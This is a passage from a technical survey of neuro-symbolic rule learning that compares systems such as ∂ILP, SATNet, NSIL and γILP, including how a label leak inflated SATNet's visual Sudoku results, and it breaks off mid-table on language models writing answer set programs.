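All the weights start at 0, so each rule has a one-third share and each example has a truth value of 0.33. The loss is 1.10 for the positive example and 0.41 for each negative one. The derivative of the total loss is −1 for the first rule's weight and +0.5 for each of the others. With a step size of 1, the weights become 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which gives the shares in the fourth column. After ten steps, the total loss has fallen from 1.91 to 0.07.

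To extract the final program, Evans and Grefenstette keep every rule with a share above 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary. After ten steps, only the correct rule is above that threshold.

The soft values depend on the number of rounds. At the start of training, a second round would raise 0.33 to 0.56 even though it derives nothing new, because the fourth step counts the same derivation twice. The effect disappears once one rule has the whole share.

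### What ∂ILP learned

The actual grandparent experiment was harder, because the facts used *father* and *mother* and the template contained an invented predicate with two arguments. ∂ILP learned that X is a grandparent of Y if the invented predicate holds between X and some Z and between Z and Y. It also learned that the invented predicate holds between X and Y if X is the father or mother of Y. The invented predicate therefore meant *parent*, which was not among the predicates supplied.

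Evans and Grefenstette ran 20 such tasks 200 times each, from different random starting weights. They also replaced the product in the first step with the other two fuzzy functions for "and". The table gives the percentage of runs that learned a program that was correct on new data:

| Task | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers, with one invented predicate | 100 | 44 | 52 |
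| Grandparent | 96.5 | 61 | 0 |
| Length of a list | 92.5 | 59 | 6 |
| Multiples of 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Multiples of 5 | 14 | 35 | 3.5 |

The system could learn the grandparent rule with some truth functions but not with others. The low success rates for multiples matter less than they seem to, because the user can run the system many times and keep the program with the lowest training loss. The rules can't mention particular numbers, so they have little scope for memorising the training data.

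∂ILP solved all 20 tasks at least some of the time. Metagol, a classical system, solved 17 and went into infinite loops on the other three. With 10% of the labels wrong, ∂ILP's error stayed at or near zero on five of six tasks. But its memory use grows with the product of the sizes of the two lists of candidate rules, so the tasks had to be small.

Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates "the key weakness" of such systems, including their own. Their templates specify less about the rules than Metagol's, which fix the position of every variable. They also tried generating templates automatically, starting with the simplest, but this required a large cluster of machines.

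### Rule learning with Logical Neural Networks

Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues at IBM used this comparison of fuzzy functions to argue for trainable connectives. Their method, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, starts from a tree-shaped template. Each inner node is a connective, and each leaf is an empty place for a predicate, with a list of predicates that could fill it. The tree also fixes which variables the leaves share.

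For grandparents, the tree has an "and" node with the leaves P(X, Z) and Q(Z, Y), and both leaves could list *father*, *mother* and *married*. A leaf computes its truth value as

$$1 - f\Big(\beta - \sum_i w_i x_i\Big),$$

where *x* holds the truth values of the listed predicates for the same pair of people, and *f* is the same cut-off function as in the "and" neuron. With β = 1 and weights of 1, 1 and 0, the leaf is true if the first person is the other's father or mother. The "and" node then combines the two leaves with trainable weights and a bias. If several people could be Z, the system keeps the largest value.

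NeuralLP, a rule learner from 2017, uses attention to fill each leaf of a rule with a weighted average of predicates, whose weights add up to 1. If *father* and *mother* each have a weight of 0.5, a father counts as only half a parent, and a grandfather reached through two such steps gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Sen and colleagues stress that attention can also spread small weights over many predicates, which makes the rule hard to read.

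The weights of an "and" node have to stay within the limits that make it behave as "and". Sen and colleagues build these limits into the network by writing the parameters as combinations of the corners and edges of the permitted region, so ordinary backpropagation can't move them outside it.

#### Moving across a grid

In the first test, an agent had to reach a target on a 5 × 5 grid. The template for each move combined one condition about obstacles with one about the target. Each leaf listed eight predicates, covering the four directions and their negations. The agent earned +1 for moving towards the target, −1 for moving away and −2 for stepping on an obstacle.

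After about 20 training grids with three obstacles each, the system had learned almost perfect rules, which Sen and colleagues tested on grids with 12 obstacles. For example, the agent goes south if the target is to the south and no obstacle is immediately to the south. NeuralLP needed many more training grids. If each leaf settles on one predicate, the template allows only 8 × 8 = 64 rules per move, so it had already greatly narrowed the search before training began.

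#### Completing knowledge bases

The second test used collections of facts with some links missing. Given a person and the relation "speaks", for example, the system ranks all the possible languages. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. CTP is a theorem prover that learns which rules to try, and RNNLogic learns a weighted mixture of paths through the facts. These results are from 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest:

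| Facts about | NeuralLP | CTP | RNNLogic | Logical Neural Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 48.8 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 81.9 |
| Medicine (UMLS) | 55.3 | 80.1 | 71.0 | 90.0 |
| Word meanings (WN18RR) | 33.7 | too slow | 45.5 | 47.3 |
| General knowledge (FB15K-237) | 17.4 | too slow | 28.8 | 30.7 |

For the comparison in the last column, Sen and colleagues used a simpler design without learned "and" connectives. They treated each path, up to a maximum length of three to five links, as a single predicate. One leaf learned a weight for each path, so training produced a weighted list of paths.

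Some of the paths make good rules, such as one that infers a person's language from the languages spoken in their country. Another uses the place where a crew member got married to infer where a film was released. This rule is easy to read and may help with ranking, but it describes a correlation in the data.

A smaller test on countries had a known correct rule, that a country is in a region if a neighbour of one of its neighbours is in that region. NeuralLP scored 92.2 out of 100 and Logical Neural Networks 91.3. The weights of the Logical Neural Network matched the correct rule almost exactly, but none of the five rules extracted from NeuralLP was correct. A high score therefore doesn't show that the rules extracted from a system are the ones that produce its answers.

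### ANDRE

In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) aim to remove both the templates and the usual fuzzy functions. The user lists atoms that might appear in a rule's body, and training decides whether each rule uses an atom, negates it or leaves it out. The system represents these options with three probabilities that add up to 1. An omitted atom gets the value 1, which has no effect on an "and". With six candidate atoms, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible rule bodies.

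For "and", ANDRE takes a weighted average that gives smaller inputs much larger weights, so the result is close to the minimum. With its standard setting, inputs of 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.712, and ten inputs of 0.8 give 0.8, whereas a product would shrink towards 0. "Or" works the same way but gives larger inputs more weight. Oddly, raising the 0.8 in the first example to 0.9 lowers the "and" result to 0.704, which an ordinary "and" would never do.

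Extra terms in the loss encourage rules in which every variable in the head also appears in the body, and every variable that appears only in the body links at least two atoms. Sharifi and colleagues try several values for the number of rules and keep the most accurate model.

In the ANDRE paper's comparison, ANDRE solved all ten classical tasks, as did DFORL, an earlier differentiable learner. On the grandparent task, ANDRE found four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. The paper's table lists ∂ILP at 0% accuracy on even numbers, which is hard to reconcile with ∂ILP's success in every run of one version of that task in 2018.

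ANDRE reached a mean reciprocal rank of 83.1 on relations between nations, compared with 78.9 for DFORL, and 77.2 on the medical facts, compared with 75.0 for DFORL. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above. NeuralLP scores 66.7 on the medical facts in this study but 55.3 in the earlier one, so the test procedures must differ.

The gap was wider on artificial data, where each input was a truth value between 0 and 1 and the label came from a hidden set of rules. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent:

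| Hidden rules | DFORL, clean labels | ANDRE, clean labels | DFORL, some wrong labels | ANDRE, some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85 | 92 | 61 | 71 |
| Two | 73 | 94 | 52 | 71 |
| Three | 70 | 90 | 48 | 75 |

Replacing ANDRE's connectives with products reduced its accuracy from 92% to 76%, but Sharifi and colleagues made the labels in a way that favours functions close to the minimum. In their worked example, an "and" is true if each input is above 0.5, so two inputs of 0.6 give a true label. Their minimum, 0.6, is above the cut-off, while their product, 0.36, is below it. The experiment shows that a truth function works well when the data follow it, and other data could favour the product.

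### Whether the rules are "discovered"

In all three systems, the user provides much of the logic before training starts:

| | ∂ILP | Logical Neural Networks | ANDRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named predicates | User | User, with a list for each leaf | User, with the variables already in place |
| Invented predicates | User sets the number, training the meaning | None | None |
| Shape of the rules | Two rules of two atoms per predicate, and the user sets the number of extra variables | User draws the tree | Any selection of the listed atoms |
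| Truth functions | Fixed | Learned within limits | Fixed |
| Choice left to training | A pair of rules per predicate | Predicates for the leaves, weights of the connectives | Use, negate or omit each atom |

ANDRE's list of atoms works much like a template. To learn the predecessor relation, for example, the system received a single candidate atom, "X is the successor of Y", with the variables in the right places. It only had to learn whether to use the atom, negate it or omit it.

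Most of these results are better described as "selected" than "discovered". The strongest case for "discovered" is ∂ILP's invented predicates. When it learned even numbers, it invented a predicate for the successors of even numbers, which are the odd numbers, and defined a number as even if it is zero or the successor of an odd number. The template included a one-argument predicate, but training determined its meaning.

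A rule learner's accuracy doesn't show whether training learned the structure of its rules. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested which parts of a rule-based classifier matter most. Random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner they tested. Their own system, FLARE, also learns the conditions of its rules. On a standard collection of classification tasks, it beat the other rule learners by 8 to 12 points and came within about one point of tuned gradient-boosted trees, a strong conventional method.

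### Neural Logic Machines

*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) replaced the connectives with small neural networks. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (2021) describes this design as simulating forward chaining, the kind of deduction that Datalog uses. Each layer carries out a round of deduction, in which a small network takes the truth values of all the predicates for a group of objects and produces the truth values of new, unnamed predicates. The same network handles every group, so a trained machine works with any number of objects. Machines trained on short arrays sorted longer arrays perfectly.

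This behaviour suggests a general rule, and Dong and colleagues write that the machines "can recover lifted rules", meaning rules with variables. But Sen and colleagues object that there is no standard way to translate the small networks into logic. Suppose a unit has three inputs, each with a weight of 10, and a bias of −15. Its output is close to 1 if at least two inputs are true, so it computes neither "and" nor "or", but it can be written as "(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)". In principle, any unit whose inputs are all true or false can be translated into a formula from its truth table, but the table doubles in size with each input and has about a million rows for 20 inputs. When inputs take intermediate values, the formula may no longer match the unit.

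Neural Logic Machines therefore learn their truth functions and formula structure together, in a form that can be run but not easily read.

### Logic gate networks

In logic gate networks, training chooses one of the sixteen two-input Boolean functions for each gate, so the finished network is an exact logical formula. The formula is hard for a person to interpret because its inputs are usually bits taken from an image, such as whether a pixel is brighter than some level, and the gates and their outputs have no names. For example, a gate might compute "this pixel is bright and that gate is off".

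A network that does well in training can also get worse when each gate is limited to one function. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) link this drop, called the discretisation gap, to gates that training leaves unused, which made up almost half the network in earlier designs. They added random noise to the choice of function and computed the output during training with only the chosen function. The gap shrank by 98%, no gates remained unused, and training was 4.5 times as fast.

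*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) changes the last step instead. Its method estimates how each choice of gate function would affect the task and uses that estimate to decide when to fix a gate, rather than simply keeping each gate's most probable function.

### A test for learned rules

The discretisation gap suggests a test for any system that claims to learn rules:

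1. Turn the learned weights into definite choices, using a threshold set in advance.
2. Run the resulting rules alone, with ordinary true-or-false logic, on data that training did not use.
3. Compare their accuracy with that of the original soft model.

If accuracy barely changes, the rules account for the system's answers. If it falls sharply, part of what the system learned lies in the weights. A second comparison, with rules picked at random from the same template, shows how much training added to the user's choices.

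In the grandparent example, the accuracy of the extracted program depends on when training stops. After one step, the soft model gets all three examples right if values above 0.5 count as true. But all three rules have shares above 0.1, so the extracted program would also classify parents and siblings as grandparents and get two of the three examples wrong. After ten steps, the extracted rule gets all three examples right.

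∂ILP does well on this test when its data are clean. Unless training gets stuck, one pair of rules ends up with nearly all the weight, so extracting the rules changes nothing. But rules that pass the test can still be wrong. Evans and Grefenstette expect that if every label in the even-number task were swapped, the system would learn a definite rule for odd numbers.

ANDRE's results are more sensitive to the threshold. It keeps an atom only if the entropy of the three probabilities is within a limit of 0.4 for clean data or 0.8 for noisy data. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, so the same trained weights would give a rule that includes the atom under the noisy-data limit and omits it under the clean-data limit. With wrong labels in the data, ANDRE recovered 9 of 14 hidden rules.

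Running the printed rules can also reveal mistakes. On the graph connectivity task, ANDRE's output includes the rule that X is connected to Y if there is an edge from Y to X. In the 2018 version of this task, edges are directed, and the rule would connect node c to node b, which is not among the positive examples.

NeuralLP would probably fail on the countries task, since its five extracted rules don't include the correct one. The Logical Neural Network's weights on that task and on the grid are close to definite choices, but Sen and colleagues report no accuracy for the rounded rules. Their knowledge-base results depend on weighing many paths against one another, so keeping only the strongest path would probably reduce accuracy there.

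The test needs a different first step for Neural Logic Machines because their weights don't correspond to choices between rules. One could round the output of every unit to 0 or 1 after each layer. If accuracy stayed about the same, the machine would be working with predicates that are either true or false, and each unit would have a truth table, even if nobody could write it down compactly.

A system that fails the test can still be useful. When rules have exceptions, the weights are part of what the system learned, so a list of rules without their weights describes the system incompletely.

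## Learning the rules and the meaning of the symbols together

∂ILP and similar systems learn rules from facts that are already symbolic, and DeepProbLog learns symbols with the help of rules written by a person. Learning both from raw inputs and task labels is harder because each normally depends on the other. If the inputs are images of digits, for example, the network needs a rule that connects its outputs to the label before it can learn what a 3 looks like, but the rule learner can test a rule only if it is given the digits in the images.

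*Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (Dai and Muggleton, 2020) illustrates this with three images and the label 6. If the network reads the images as 1, 2 and 3, the label could be their sum or their product. If it misreads the first image as a 2, "multiply the last two digits" also fits. Under that rule, nothing corrects the mistake, because the first image does not affect the answer.

Three images of digits have 1,000 possible readings. If the rule must be addition, 28 of them fit the label 6. If the rule could also be multiplication, 31 fit, and if "multiply the last two digits" is also allowed, 67 fit. A learner that can use any function can't exclude any reading, so the label gives it no information about the digits.

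The difficulty disappears if the network has already been trained to recognize the symbols, but then somebody has to label examples of them first. In *FFNSL*, Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021) trained networks on labelled images of cards and digits, then passed the networks' predictions to a symbolic rule learner. They weighted each prediction by the network's confidence, so the learner could ignore doubtful ones. One task was to learn the rule for who wins a round of cards, and another was to learn what makes a Sudoku grid valid. The learned rules were more accurate than random forests and neural networks, even when some of the cards came from unfamiliar decks or the digits were turned on their sides.

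### SATNet: a layer that learns constraints

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) builds a network layer around maximum satisfiability. A maximum satisfiability problem has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each an "or" of some variables or their negations. The task is to find the assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. For Sudoku, each combination of a cell and a digit gets its own variable, such as "the top left cell contains a 7", which makes 81 × 9 = 729 variables. If A and B are the variables for a 7 in two cells of the same row, the clause "not A, or not B" forbids both cells from containing a 7.

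Usually a person writes the clauses, but SATNet learns them as a matrix of numbers with one row per clause and one column per variable. An ordinary clause would have a 1 for each variable that appears unnegated, a −1 for each negated variable and a 0 for the others. In SATNet, training can set the entries to any real number.

To make the problem differentiable, the layer replaces every variable with a vector of length 1. One extra vector represents "true". A variable has probability 1 if its vector points the same way as the "true" vector, 0.5 if it is at right angles to it, and 0 if it points the opposite way. The layer holds the vectors of the known variables fixed and updates the unknown ones in turn until they stop changing. Each update points a vector away from a weighted sum of all the other vectors, with weights from the clause matrix.

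If the only clause is "not A, or not B", and B is known but A is not, the weighted sum for A is a multiple of the sum of the vectors for "true" and B. If B is true, these two vectors point the same way, so A ends up pointing the opposite way and is false. If B is false, they cancel out and the clause has no effect on A. Both results match ordinary logic.

The layer computes the gradient of the final solution directly, without storing every update. The gradient reaches both the clause matrix and the layer's inputs, so an image classifier placed in front of the layer can train through it. The user chooses the 729 variables, the maximum number of clauses and the number of auxiliary variables, which give the layer some working memory, but doesn't write the rules of Sudoku.

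Wang and colleagues trained the layer on 9,000 symbolic puzzles with their solutions, and it solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. In the visual version, a convolutional network read each puzzle as 81 images of handwritten digits, with a 0 for each empty cell, and passed its scores to the layer. This system solved 63.2% of the test puzzles. Wang and colleagues put the ceiling at 74.8%, the chance that a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy reads all 36.2 filled cells of an average puzzle correctly. The system seemed to have learned the digits and the rules together from solved puzzles.

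### How the digit labels leaked

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023), first presented at a conference in 2020, explained this success. The filled cells differ from puzzle to puzzle, so the layer always returns all 729 variables and copies the ones it received as inputs. The original code then compared all 729 with the completed grid.

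In symbolic Sudoku this is harmless, because the copied values are correct and add nothing to the loss. In visual Sudoku, the copied values are the network's predictions from the images. If the network classifies an image as a 4 and the completed grid has a 7 in that cell, the loss pushes the network towards 7, just as a digit label would. The 9,000 training puzzles had an average of 36.2 filled cells each, so they supplied about 326,000 of these labels.

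Chang and colleagues masked the copied variables so that only the empty cells counted towards the loss, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows the average percentage of puzzles solved:

| | Symbolic, original | Symbolic, masked | Visual, original | Visual, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles | 99.7 | 99.7 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Test puzzles | 97.6 | 97.6 | 11.9 | 0.0 |

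Without the leak, the digit classifier never did better than chance. Even with it, eight of the ten seeds failed completely, which is why the average in the third column is so far below 63.2%. In the two successful runs, the share of solved puzzles stayed at zero until the leaked labels had taught the network to read digits, and then it rose. SATNet had therefore learned in two supervised stages. Chang and colleagues point out that if digit labels are available, it is better to train a classifier on them separately.

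The symbolic result stands. SATNet learns the constraints of Sudoku from solved grids, but it doesn't also learn to read the digits.

### The MNIST mapping test

Visual Sudoku is a demanding test, because a system usually has to read about 36 digits correctly to solve one puzzle. Chang and colleagues therefore designed a much easier test. A network reads a single image and sets ten input variables, and the logic layer only has to learn which input goes with which of ten output variables, one per digit. Reading the image and learning the mapping are each easy alone, so they set the pass mark at 99%.

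The result depended heavily on how fast each part learned. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent, with the number of runs out of ten that did no better than chance in brackets:

| Learning rate of the SATNet layer | Network rate 0.001 | Network rate 0.0001 | Network rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.9 (9) | 90.0 (1) | 96.3 (0) |
| 0.0001 | 17.4 (8) | 74.6 (0) | 96.1 (0) |
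| 0.00001 | 14.8 (9) | 31.7 (5) | 72.4 (0) |

A version with ordinary network layers in place of SATNet averaged 72.1% accuracy and failed in three runs. The image network has to learn more slowly than the SATNet layer, presumably because the gradient it receives is useless until the layer has settled on some mapping. Training also failed with too few clauses or too many auxiliary variables. Accuracy reached 99.1% with a different optimiser for the image network and separate yes-or-no outputs instead of scores that add up to 1. Every model that Chang and colleagues tested still failed at visual Sudoku.

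Passing the test doesn't show that the symbols have their intended meanings. The network could code every 3 as an 8, and the layer could turn the 8 back into a 3.

### Repairing SATNet

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, made the leak impossible by removing the filled cells from the labels altogether. They then trained in three stages:

1. InfoGAN, a generative network, sorted the digit images into nine groups without any labels. In a good run, about 95% of the images landed in the right group. A smaller network learned to reproduce the grouping.
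2. With that network frozen, the SATNet layer trained on the group numbers. A special loss compared the layer's answers for each group with the cells labelled 1, 2, 3 and so on, and looked for the best match.
3. Once the matching was clear, they fixed it, switched to an ordinary loss and trained both parts together.

In the second stage, only 22% of individual cells were right, but that was enough to work out which group stood for which digit. The final system solved 64.8% of test puzzles, up from 0%. The leaky version solved 66.5% in a rerun.

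Topan and colleagues also traced the failed seeds to a bug in the gradient calculation and to the way the code returned the predictions for the filled cells. Correcting both made training stable, so the eight failures were due more to the software than to the method. The collapse to 0% without labels still occurred.

Only the sorting of images is unsupervised here, and how well it works depends on the images. The sorting must be about 88% accurate for the later stages to work, and four of ten InfoGAN runs fell short. MNIST suits this method because the digit's shape is one of the most obvious ways the images differ. The user also has to know that there are nine groups.

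The matching stage depends on two properties of Sudoku. Swapping every 3 with every 5 turns a valid grid into another valid grid, so the layer can learn the constraints before anyone knows which group is which digit. The answers also use the same nine symbols as the images. Digit sums have neither property, so this kind of matching wouldn't work for them without changes.

### NSIL: searching for the program

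*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) presents NSIL, which trains a neural network by gradient descent while a separate symbolic learner searches for an answer set program that connects the network's symbols to the task labels. NSIL doesn't make the rules differentiable, so no gradient reaches the program.

The user supplies the possible concept values, such as the digits 0 to 9, and the relations and operations that define the search space. The training data contain only images and task labels. The loop runs as follows:

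1. The symbolic learner finds a short program that can produce every label in the training data. The network starts with random weights.
2. The network trains for one pass through the data against this program, using NeurASP's learning rule, which counts every reading that fits the label.
3. NSIL measures how well the network and the program do together and updates a set of weighted corrective examples.
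4. The learner searches for a new program that takes these examples into account. Steps 2 to 4 repeat a fixed number of times.

#### Corrective examples

A corrective example pairs a sequence of concept values with a label that the sequence should or should not produce, such as the digits 1 and 2 with the label 3. The learner looks for the program with the lowest score, which is the program's length plus the weights of all the examples it gets wrong.

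NSIL sets the weights from two measurements. The first is the percentage of training examples with a given label that the system gets wrong. NSIL divides this percentage equally among the readings that the current program accepts for the label and counts each share as evidence against that reading. The second is the network's average confidence in a reading, which adds to the evidence for it and reduces the evidence against it. Weights stay between 0 and 100.

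Cunnington and colleagues give the example of a wrong program that accepts three pairs of digits for the label 3. The system gets only 5% of the examples labelled 3 right, so the other 95 points are divided equally among the three pairs, about 32 against each. The network classifies the digits in all of these examples as 1 and 2, with 75% confidence.

| Digits | Weight for "gives 3" | Weight for "does not give 3" |
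|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 32 |

The next program scores best if it keeps the pair 1 and 2 and drops the others. The method could also reinforce an error, because the network's confidence comes from training against the current program. If the network confidently read the images as 0 and 4, it would lead the search towards a program in which these digits give 3.

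#### Arithmetic

In one task, NSIL was trained on sequences of two to five images of digits, each sequence labelled with the sum of its digits. In another, the label was their product. With 3,000 training sequences, NSIL learned correct recursive programs for both tasks. The program for sums has two rules. One gives whatever "eq" returns for the list as the answer. The other applies "add" to the list and runs the program again on the result.

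The user had defined "add" as replacing the first two numbers of a list with their sum, and "eq" as returning the only number in a list of length one. The program therefore keeps adding until one number is left, so it works for lists of any length. The user had also supplied eight rule patterns, two of which match these rules exactly except that the predicate names are left open. The search chose the patterns and the predicates to fill them, including "add" for sums and "mult" for products.

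The search space can largely determine which rule is learned. On the task of adding two digits, NSIL did just as well on the full data without its corrective examples, which are the only way the network can influence the learner. The supplied operations, the preference for short programs and the requirement to produce every sum from 0 to 18 must therefore have been enough to find the addition rule. In a harder task, the label is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus nine otherwise. The first program for this task was wrong, and NSIL needed the corrective examples to find the right one.

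NSIL takes longer to learn when the search space is larger. On the second task, it took 475 seconds with the standard set of operations. When Cunnington and colleagues added subtraction, multiplication, division and eight more "plus" relations, it still found the right rules but took 16 hours.

Learning the rules reduced accuracy only when data were scarce. On two-digit sums with 24,000 training pairs, NSIL got 97.6% right, the same as NeurASP, which was given the addition rule. With 5% of the data, NSIL got 87.8% and NeurASP 91.5%. A version of the system with a network trained on digit labels also got 91.5%.

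#### Hitting sets

The hitting set problem is to decide whether *k* or fewer elements can include at least one from every set in a collection. With *k* = 2, the answer is yes for the sets {1}, {1, 3} and {4}, because 1 and 4 are enough, and no for {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, which need three elements. The problem is NP-complete.

Cunnington and colleagues replaced the elements with images of the digits 1 to 5, fixed *k* at 2 and labeled each of about 1,500 training examples yes or no. NSIL learned a program that proposes elements, marks the sets they hit and rejects any proposal that misses a set. It answered 99.6% of the test questions correctly with digits and 87.5% with photographs of clothing, where most of the errors came from misread images.

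The program can also list all the hitting sets of a collection, although the training labels only recorded whether one existed. This is a benefit of learning a program in this language, because a network trained on the same labels would not output the sets. But the user supplied the structure of each collection in symbolic form, the inequality sign, and the predicates for a chosen element and for a set that has been hit.

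### MetaAbd: committing to one reading

Dai and Muggleton's MetaAbd is the closest predecessor of NSIL. It also searches for a program from user-supplied operations and rule patterns, and it uses each candidate program to narrow down the readings of the images. For example, if the candidate adds up the digits, the label is 6, and the network is confident that the first two images show a 2 and a 3, then the third must be a 1. MetaAbd multiplies the network's probability for a reading by a prior that favours short programs, under which doubling a program's length divides its probability by four. It then keeps the best combination of program and reading and trains the network on that reading as if it were the correct label.

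NSIL trains on all the readings that fit, so an early wrong choice does less damage. Cunnington and colleagues compared the two systems on the sequence tasks:

| | Digits read correctly (sums) | Average error on sums of 100 digits | Digits read correctly (products) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAbd | 95.3% | 6.6 | 97.7% |
| NSIL | 98.4% | 4.0 | 98.3% |

MetaAbd was also very sensitive to the random seed on sums. It can't learn programs with default negation or several stable models, so it can't express the even-digit rule or the hitting set program in the form that NSIL learned. Dai and Muggleton also ran DeepProbLog on the sums with the complete program, but it did not finish training within 72 hours. They attribute this to the number of possible readings, which grows exponentially with the number of training examples.

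### Rules from raw sequences

NeurRL, the system in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, returns to gradient descent to learn both the rules and the meaning of the symbols. It cuts a time series, such as a heart recording, into short overlapping pieces. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it, turns each piece into a list of numbers. A differentiable form of *k*-means clustering groups similar pieces into "patterns". The system also divides the series into regions, so its atoms have the form "pattern 2 occurs in region 1".

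A rule network takes the values of these atoms and predicts the class of the series. Its weights show which atoms belong together in a rule. Training starts with the autoencoder alone, then continues with the autoencoder, the clusters and the rule network together, using one loss. For heart recordings, one learned rule assigns a series to the positive class if it decreases between time points 15 and 25 and increases between 30 and 40. The rule was correct for 83% of the series that met its conditions and covered 89% of the positive series.

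The grouping is unsupervised because the patterns have no labels. However, every series has a class label, and the user sets the number of patterns, the number of regions and the length of the pieces. People add the descriptions "falls" and "rises" after looking at the pieces in each group.

On 13 standard datasets, the rule network averaged 89.1% accuracy and the rules extracted from it 84.2%, so the network's answers depend partly on something the rules leave out. An earlier method that learns characteristic shapes averaged 85.9%. The 84.2% may be too high, because the paper describes selecting rules by their precision on the test data.

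The same method can tell two handwritten digits apart by treating each image as one long row of pixels. To distinguish a 1 from a 0, it learned a rule that certain small areas must all be dark. The rule concerns pixels in fixed places and doesn't involve objects or relations between them.

### First-order rules from images

*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to rules with variables. Its system, γILP, has two modes that differ in what the user supplies.

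In the first mode, the user states the relations between images. Gao and colleagues took classic tasks for rule learners, such as defining even numbers, and replaced the numbers with images of handwritten digits. The system gets no digit labels, but it does get facts such as "the number in this image comes right after the number in that one". A pre-trained encoder and a clustering step sort the images into ten groups, and a rule network then learns from the facts about the groups.

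γILP learned complete rules for four of six tasks: predecessor, odd, even and less-than. For multiples of 3 and 5, it learned only some of the correct rules, because the full definitions need four and six variables, more than it could handle in the time allowed. GPT-5 found complete rules for all six from the same kind of images, with random strings in place of the relation names.

This mode has no digit labels, but the supervision is strong. Enough facts about which image comes after which would put the ten digits in order, and the user also sets the number of groups to ten, one for each digit. A dataset of images labelled only with sums contains much less information about each digit.

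The second mode comes closer to learning from task labels alone. It uses Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles, each labelled only as fitting a hidden pattern or not. A preprocessing step cuts out the shapes, and γILP sorts them into groups and learns rules with unnamed predicates. A multimodal language model is then given images from the groups in a rule and describes what they have in common or how they are related. For the pattern "at least one red object", it described one group as red squares and another as red circles or triangles, and Gao and colleagues merged the two rules into one about red objects. The names come from a model that had already learned about colours and shapes elsewhere.

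Gao and colleagues trained on 30 pictures per pattern, tested on another 30 and reported the best of ten runs. With the stronger of two encoders, the system classified every test picture correctly for "at least one red object" and "at least one triangle". For a pattern with two pairs of matching shapes, one pair with the same colour and one with different colours, accuracy was 75% with that encoder and 64% with the weaker one. Random guessing would also reach about 64% as the best of ten attempts on 30 pictures.

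The rule learned for this last pattern was "two objects have the same shape and different colours". Every positive picture satisfies it, but so do some negative ones, because the rule doesn't require the pair with matching colours.

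## Rules written by a language model

γILP used a language model only to name groups of shapes that training had already formed. A language model can also write the rules themselves. The formula structure is then as explicit and readable as in DeepProbLog, but it comes neither from the user nor from the gradients of the task.

A language model can write rules in two ways. It can translate each new problem into logic for a solver to answer, after which the translation is not used again. Logic-LM (2023) is an early example. The model can also write a program or a set of constraints once, which a neural network then uses as it would use rules written by a person. *Prompt2DeModel* (Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues, 2024) does this for DomiKnowS, the Python framework that trained slowly in the earlier speed comparison.

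### The digit-sum rule in plain English

Suppose a user who doesn't know answer set programming asks for this: "There are two images. Each shows a digit from 0 to 9. The answer is the sum of the two digits." A language model could return the following program:

```
image(a). image(b).
{digit(I,D) : D = 0..9} = 1 :- image(I).
sum(X+Y) :- digit(a,X), digit(b,Y).
```

The middle line is a choice rule of the kind NeurASP uses for network outputs, and the last line is the addition rule. A plausible mistake is to write that line as

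```
sum(X+Y) :- digit(I,X), digit(J,Y).
```

This follows the English closely: X is a digit, Y is a digit, and the answer is X + Y. But I and J can be the same image, so the rule also adds each digit to itself. For a 3 and a 5, the program derives 6, 8 and 10. The solver reports no error because the program is valid. Whether a user notices the mistake depends on the test:

| Test | Result with the faulty rule |
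|---|---|
| Does the program run? | Yes |
| Is 8 among the sums for 3 and 5? | Yes |
| Is 8 the only sum for 4 and 4? | Yes |
| Is 8 the only sum for 3 and 5? | No, it also gives 6 and 10 |
| How many pairs of digits fit the label 7? | 8, which is correct |
| How many pairs of digits fit the label 8? | 27 instead of 9 |

The mistake doesn't affect odd labels, because doubling a digit always gives an even number. It does distort training on even labels. If the network starts with equal scores for all ten digits and the label is 8, the correct rule gives a probability of 1/9 that the first image is a 4. The faulty rule gives 10/27, or 0.37, because a 4 in either image is enough to produce an 8. Training would therefore push the network towards reading images as fours.

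This rule is too permissive. A rule can also be too strict, for example if the model writes 1..9 instead of 0..9. Label 8 then has seven pairs instead of nine, and label 0 has none, so no training could make the system answer 0.

### Translating one problem at a time

Systems like Logic-LM send the solver's error messages back to the model, which revises its program. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes two additions. One system splits complicated sentences into simpler ones before translating them. Another translates the formula back into English and then into logic again, to check whether the two formulas agree.

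Error messages mostly help with errors that stop a program from running. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, let models write answer set programs for logic puzzles and revise them after seeing the solver's output. The table counts the failed programs of four reasoning models from 2025 on two sets of logic grid puzzles and one of unusual Sudoku variants:

| Why the final program failed | Without revisions | With revisions |
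|---|---|---|
| It did not compile | 360 | 18 |
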